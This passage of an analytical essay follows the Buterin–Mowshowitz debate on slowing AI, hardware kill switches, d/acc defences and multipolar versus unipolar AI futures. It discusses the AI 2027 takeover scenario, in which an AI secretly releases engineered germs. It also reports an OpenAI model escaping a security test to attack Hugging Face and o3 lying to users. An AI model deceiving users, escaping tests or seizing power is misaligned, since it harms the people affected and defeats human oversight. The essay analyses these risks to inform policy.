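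Cheating would still be possible. Hardware made before the scheme began would lack the chip, and a country with its own factories could secretly make more hardware without it. An engineer might also find a way to disable the chip. Random inspections would catch some of this, but only if governments let the inspectors in. The scheme would therefore have to start well before anyone needed it, while many of the governments that had to agree still saw the danger as distant.

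This plan would need far more central coordination than anything in Buterin's first essay. Governments would have to make manufacturers install the chips, and three institutions would control a switch for most of the world's computing power. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one institution could shut it down by refusing to sign. A faction that captured one of them could use that threat to demand concessions. Buterin argues that the switch can do very little else. It cannot choose whose AI survives or ban a different technology, so it gives a would-be dictator less to seize than the pause institutions he had warned Wiblin about. He also rejected the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin preferred to limit everyone equally and "do the hard work" of cooperating.

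In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz agreed that liability was not strong enough. He quoted the plan for the signatures and said it showed Buterin's usual ways of thinking, but did not assess how it would work. He liked d/acc and thought its ideas worth trying on almost every margin. But he concluded that it could not solve the biggest problems because of Buterin's "allergy" to enforced coordination and central authority and the bad incentives in his proposals, though he invited others to prove him wrong.

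The charge of an allergy fits the liability proposals better than the soft pause, which is enforced global coordination. Buterin had now described a way the world could delay AGI for a time. But he had not shown that rival governments would agree to it, and he wrote in the same essay that powerful actors were becoming less cooperative. Mowshowitz disagreed about that trend, so he was more hopeful about cooperation than Buterin was.

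Buterin called both policies stopgaps. He reasoned that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, and the soft pause does not cover laptops. Mowshowitz had objected in 2023 that a delay only leaves people facing the same choice later. Buterin replied that people could use the delay to build defences against an AI taking over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another.

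### If the defenders have AI too

He tested those defences against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, the United States and China race to build superintelligence, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs, activates the germs with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

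In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), posted on 10 July, Buterin expected superhuman AI later than 2027 but did not dispute the scenario's dates. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities hardly change. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

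Buterin's biological case starts from the number of people each infected person infects. Cleaner air might divide that number by 4, tests that immediately tell people to stay home by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would divide it by 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. The weak point is testing, because a test has to recognise the germ. Without testing, the reduction is only sixfold, and a disease that would otherwise spread from each person to 18 others would still spread to three. He therefore relies on devices that continuously sequence genetic material from the environment and flag viruses nobody has seen before.

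He wanted these measures to create a high chance that an AI's attack would at least partly fail, so that an AI already in a powerful position might decide not to risk one. He did not promise that humans would win such a war, and he admitted that the measures would not stop mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

Buterin's cyber case extends an argument he had made to Wiblin. If only attackers have a superintelligent bug finder, they will break into many systems, but if everyone has one, developers will run it before releasing their code and leave attackers nothing to exploit. Buterin expected bugs to survive where people struggle to specify what they want, or where security matters little, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence was a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he had asked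 an AI research tool to compile. This is weak evidence for a forecast about superintelligence, and he acknowledged that many security experts are less optimistic. His better argument is that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write secure code, superintelligence is weaker than the scenario assumes.

To counter persuasion, Buterin wants each person to have a loyal AI that runs on her own device, so that she faces a super-persuader with the help of an analyst only slightly less capable. He doubts that everyone could have one within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions. Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong the next day so that he could annotate it (Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*).

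All three cases require several AIs that stay close in capability, some of which must remain on the side of humans. Buterin stated part of this himself, for example that local security forces must not all be puppets of Consensus-1, and that Consensus-1 must not be able to hack every country's defences at once. A sudden leap like the one he described in 2024 could break those conditions before the second-strongest AI had installed anything.

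Air filters and secure code make it harder for an AI to seize power, but they don't reduce the competitive pressure on owners to hand power to their AIs, which was Mowshowitz's main worry in 2023. A loyal AI assistant might warn its owner against handing over power, but the warning would not remove the pressure.

Buterin's policy conclusions could even strengthen that pressure. He wanted AI technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and he argued that American laboratories racing to beat China would make everyone less safe. If he is right, keeping rivals close in power makes it harder for one of them to destroy the rest, but it also leaves more of them competing.

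But Buterin did not want the rivals to go faster. He wrote in *My response to AI 2027* that superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He thought the least intrusive way to slow its development was probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and noted that the technology for securing computers could also help inspectors verify compliance. He expected military-linked developers to push hard for an exemption and insisted that governments refuse, because stopping everyone else could leave the most dangerous work to those developers.

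## 2026: one AI power or many

Buterin's defences against an AI takeover work only if several AIs stay close in capability. In 2026 he argued for spreading advanced AI among many people and countries, and attacked plans that rely on one trustworthy company getting ahead. Mowshowitz considered the same choice that summer and disliked both options.

### Buterin's case for many

In March 2026, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm. Verdon argued for developing AI as fast as possible. Buterin warned that powerful AI might spread to people who would use it to cause a catastrophe, or that it might make authoritarian rule permanent, as he had warned in 2023. Coinlive reported that the second possibility is the one that keeps him awake.

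Spreading AI makes a permanent dictatorship harder to establish, but it also gives more people the means to do terrible damage. Buterin offers d/acc as a way to live with that risk. His idea is that if people are hard to attack, they can survive many others having powerful AI.

Buterin had described his aims more fully in February, after someone suggested that he "work on AGI". According to Erdscribe's summary of his reply, *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he objected that the phrase means doing what somebody else would do two months later anyway, just to be the one at the top. He wanted to use Ethereum to let AIs with different owners work together. One AI could hire another and demand a deposit, which the second would lose if it cheated. He expected authority over AI to centralize without such a market, because a large company can coordinate its own AIs internally.

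Buterin also wants people to run AI on their own computers, where it could check a financial application's code before they trusted the application with money. This partly answers Nielsen's worry that open-source tools help only the few people who can understand them. But Buterin's approach also gives AI more to decide. He thinks prediction markets and decentralized voting have struggled because people have too little attention to spare, and he wants AI to supply that attention.

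In his March talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) said AI should be "a bicycle for the mind" instead of a car whose passenger falls asleep. He said an AI agent that handles money should act alone in some situations and ask for confirmation in others. He also complained that everyone speaks through a handful of models. There may be twenty, he said, but they "really are more like three", and developers generally train open-source models on the outputs of existing ones. A small quirk in one model could then pull the whole world in one direction. His complaint also weakens the case for relying on openness alone, since a thousand organisations running copies of one model would share its faults.

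One idea in the talk addresses his old complaint that OpenAI's board had acted on secret information. Each member of a large group could send an AI "shadow" of herself into a sealed computation. The shadow would process the secret information and output only a decision, so the group could use confidential material without leaking it. But each member would be trusting an AI to decide for her, based on evidence she could not see.

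Buterin conceded that collaborative AI would be harder to scale to "$10 trillion within two years" than AI that automates everything. Mowshowitz had pointed to the same disadvantage in 2023. Buterin thinks most people would prefer collaborative AI, but that will protect it only if they pay extra for it or vote for laws that favour it.

Buterin's position on speed had hardly changed since he proposed the soft pause. Coinlive reported that he told Verdon that AGI would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he questioned whether humanity could choose the eight-year path. Earlier that month he had disagreed with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to stop construction of AI data centres. Basu (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* that Buterin preferred controls on 90–99%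 of computing power, the same range as in the soft pause.

### Should the careful companies race?

By late 2026 some people who feared AI were arguing for a leader. Scott Alexander, who had co-written *AI 2027*, published an essay against what he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), whose supporters want employees who think their company is endangering the world to quit and tell the public why. Alexander preferred a worldwide pause but wanted a fallback, which he called Plan C. Under Plan C, companies that care about alignment would build up a lead and agree among themselves to pause when AI became truly dangerous. They would use the time to make one AI safe, then release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

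Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He claimed only "medium confidence" in his views, but he thought Plan C amounted in practice to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since in both cases a group decides that it is good and must therefore be first. He judged the plan by a standard from Alexander's own earlier writing, which favoured "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over weapons such as violence, which work equally well for anyone.

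Buterin also doubted that Plan C would produce a single careful leader. If several companies followed it, each might see the others' faster development or weaker safeguards as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). They would then race one another, and the pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy. He added that the leading companies' plans for sharing profits gave people in other countries no enforceable claim.

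Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first. Alexander accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree. Buterin's criticism therefore applies to Alexander's fallback for that case, and anyone who rejects that fallback needs to propose a better one.

Buterin's alternative is to distribute defensive AI so that nobody has a decisive advantage. He sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone can use to run a copy. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that he wants cross-border oversight. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would store parts of one model's weights in different jurisdictions so that no organisation could easily control it. Several countries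 would then share control of one AI instead of having many rival AIs, which might reduce both the competition and the danger of a dictator. This would work only if nobody built an equally strong AI outside the arrangement.

### Mowshowitz's choice of poisons

Mowshowitz had discussed the choice in August in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz. He sees advantages in a unipolar world, where one actor controls the strongest AI. No ruthless competitor is about to overtake that AI, so it does not have to be perfectly efficient, and people can reserve parts of life for human decisions. But somebody must control it, and he asked who would do so and how.

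In a multipolar world, several rivals control such AIs and nobody steers the outcome, so the competition Mowshowitz had described in 2023 pushes people out of decisions. He said all the options "sound terrifying". He thought many people reject concentrated power because they understand it, then hope superintelligence isn't real, without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the problems of a multipolar world.

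He did not name Buterin, and the description only partly fits Buterin, who takes superintelligence seriously and said in 2023 that a balance among many AIs would probably not last. But in his 2026 statements, Buterin still doesn't explain what would keep competition from pushing people out of decisions.

Labenz told Mowshowitz that the researcher David Dalrymple had lowered his estimate of the chance of doom from about 70% to under 5%, because he expected developers to move towards training methods that make AI good. Applying his earlier argument about alignment, Mowshowitz replied that a 95% chance of solving alignment would mean *at least* a 5% chance of doom, because competition could leave humans powerless even if alignment succeeded.

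By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI's o3 was the best reasoning model of its time and lied to users constantly, but people used it because it was smarter. This supports his view that customers will tolerate serious faults to get more capability. It is weaker evidence that they would give up control, and he says he himself looked for reasons to switch once other models were good enough.

He endorsed neither world and told developers to slow down. His greatest fear is that AI will automate AI research, with each model helping to build the next one in less time. This could shift the balance of power by turning a small lead into a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the first new generation of AI takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit within a year. A rival that starts three months late is one generation behind after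 nine months. After a little over eleven months, the leader has finished four generations and the rival only one. If every generation took six months, the rival would never be more than one behind.

Shortages of computing power would probably interrupt such a sequence. But automated research could plausibly reduce many AI builders to one before anyone had chosen that outcome, so Buterin has as much reason as Mowshowitz to want that research slowed.

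Mowshowitz thinks delaying public releases is the wrong approach, because a company could keep using its unreleased model for research and draw further ahead of everyone else. He would instead restrict training runs, and perhaps how much computing power a company may use to run an unreleased model. He distinguishes this from a pause, because AI would still improve quickly. Buterin's soft pause also restricts computing power, but it is an emergency switch for nearly all industrial hardware, while Mowshowitz's restrictions would apply continuously to the leading companies.

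### What a lead is worth

Mowshowitz also disagreed with Alexander's essay. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. But Mowshowitz accepted what he considered Alexander's strongest point, that a worldwide pause would be best but probably will not happen, and that many of the futures that go well depend on Plan C. Buterin considers Plan C a moral mistake.

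Their disagreement over open models became clearer in December, when American agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of cryptography. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI would gain abilities nobody had anticipated, and that the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to prepare before others have the same ability. Publishing the weights of the strongest models would end that lead, and nobody could recall the copies. Buterin, by contrast, worries that the leader could use its lead to take power permanently.

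Mowshowitz did not conclude that the leader should build superintelligence. A day later, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised plans to let AIs take charge. He wrote that every alternative he knew of was worse or would collapse, except not building superintelligent AI.

Mowshowitz also considered a plan similar to d/acc from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and help people monitor and contain them. Mowshowitz praised Barak's essay but pointed out that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak did not know how to set. He said it would be really good if someone came up with a better plan.

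### Liability for developers

In the August interview, Labenz asked whether companies could agree on simple rules for training, such as a limit on the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a checker can verify. Mowshowitz doubted that such rules would remove most of the risk even if everyone obeyed them, and he opposed writing them into law because governments are slow to undo technical requirements. He compared the idea to the European Union's rule that made Apple adopt USB-C, which is the best plug today but may not always be. He also expected developers to get round any ban with a new method, which would probably be worse because they have had years to learn the faults of their current methods.

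Mowshowitz preferred strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. If an AI did something that would be a crime for a human to do intentionally, the developer would be responsible, unless somebody had actively fooled the AI. He thought criminal liability might apply too. He summed up the approach by saying that developers must get it right, but "I'm not telling you how to do it".

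His argument depends on whether an AI harms its own user or outsiders. A user whose AI wipes her hard drive chose the tool and benefits when it works well. Outsiders haven't accepted the risk in exchange for those benefits. An OpenAI model had recently broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take that risk.

Like Mowshowitz, Buterin wants courts to hold someone liable for harm, and neither man wants officials to dictate technical details. But Buterin's 2025 proposal placed liability on users first because they decide what the AI does. That reasoning is weak when an AI acts against its user's wishes, since the developer has more power to prevent it. Strict liability would also be a heavy burden on developers who publish their models' weights, because they would be liable for copies they could not switch off.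 Buterin had wanted his "tax" on control to exempt people who build things they do not control. Mowshowitz objected in 2025 that liability is inadequate for catastrophes, and that objection still applies to his own proposal.

### Cybersecurity as a test of d/acc

Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but added that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. Cybersecurity is a useful test of his argument because the same AI can find a software flaw for a defender or an attacker.

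The number of software flaws that AI finds does not show whether defenders are winning. If researchers found 1,000 flaws one year and, with better AI, 2,000 the next, software would not necessarily have become twice as dangerous. Many of the flaws might have existed for years, and finding them is the first step towards removing them.

If attackers exploit 1% of the flaws in both years, the number of exploited flaws still rises from 10 to 20. Attackers may also exploit a flaw long after someone records it, or without anyone noticing.

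Repairs could be a bigger problem. If programmers can fix only 500 flaws a year, 500 known flaws remain at the end of the first year and 2,000 at the end of the second. Better bug finders help defenders much less if repairs do not speed up too.

This complicates Buterin's argument that developers will run a superintelligent bug finder before they release their code. The argument is strongest for new software. For software already in use, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it, and until then an attacker with a similar AI can find the same flaw. A closed model gives defenders a head start, but it helps only if the fixes arrive before others catch up. The same problem applies to the new cryptography called for in the December appeal, which protects only the organisations that install it. Mowshowitz told his readers to upgrade.

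Mowshowitz already accepts that defensive technology is worth building, so better results here would not settle his dispute with Buterin. The bug finders are tools that people direct, not competitors with humans for control of the economy. A backlog of repairs would add to the pressure he describes, because the obvious remedy is to let AI write and install repairs without human review. That would still be a much smaller step than giving AI control of the economy.

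Biology may not go the same way. Mowshowitz told Labenz that cyberattacks give gradual warning because attackers reach the easiest targets first. An engineered germ, by contrast, either spreads well enough to sustain a pandemic or does not. He put the chance of a serious biological incident in the following year at roughly 5%.

### Attempts at a collective choice

In 2023 Mowshowitz asked how people could collectively choose a safer kind of AI when competition pushed them the other way. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development but did not propose a specific pace.

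Mowshowitz thought the point of the letter was to show that ordinary employees, who have no reason to exaggerate their products, were worried. He defended Altman's decision not to sign, arguing that cynics might have dismissed the letter as marketing if Altman had signed. As a first step, Mowshowitz wanted the government to promise not to use competition law against companies that cooperate on safety, so that they could test one another's models and agree on limits.

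Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

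The waiting period addresses the danger that Mowshowitz described in August. If each generation is built with help from the one before, a wait of that length allows at most four to six generations a year, however fast the AI works. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger", so the rule would need a good definition of that phrase. The rule also limits only the speed of development, so companies could still build AI that replaces people.

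These laws would rely on coercion, so they would not provide the voluntary, decentralized choice that Mowshowitz asked about. They would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, objected in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

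Buterin published his attack on Plan C two days before Amodei's essay. He has consistently preferred limits that apply to every country, and American laws designed to preserve an American lead would not meet that standard. Mowshowitz is more willing to start with American companies, but he also told Labenz that governments should open the same channels to China and start building the means to verify an agreement, both of which Buterin's soft pause would need.
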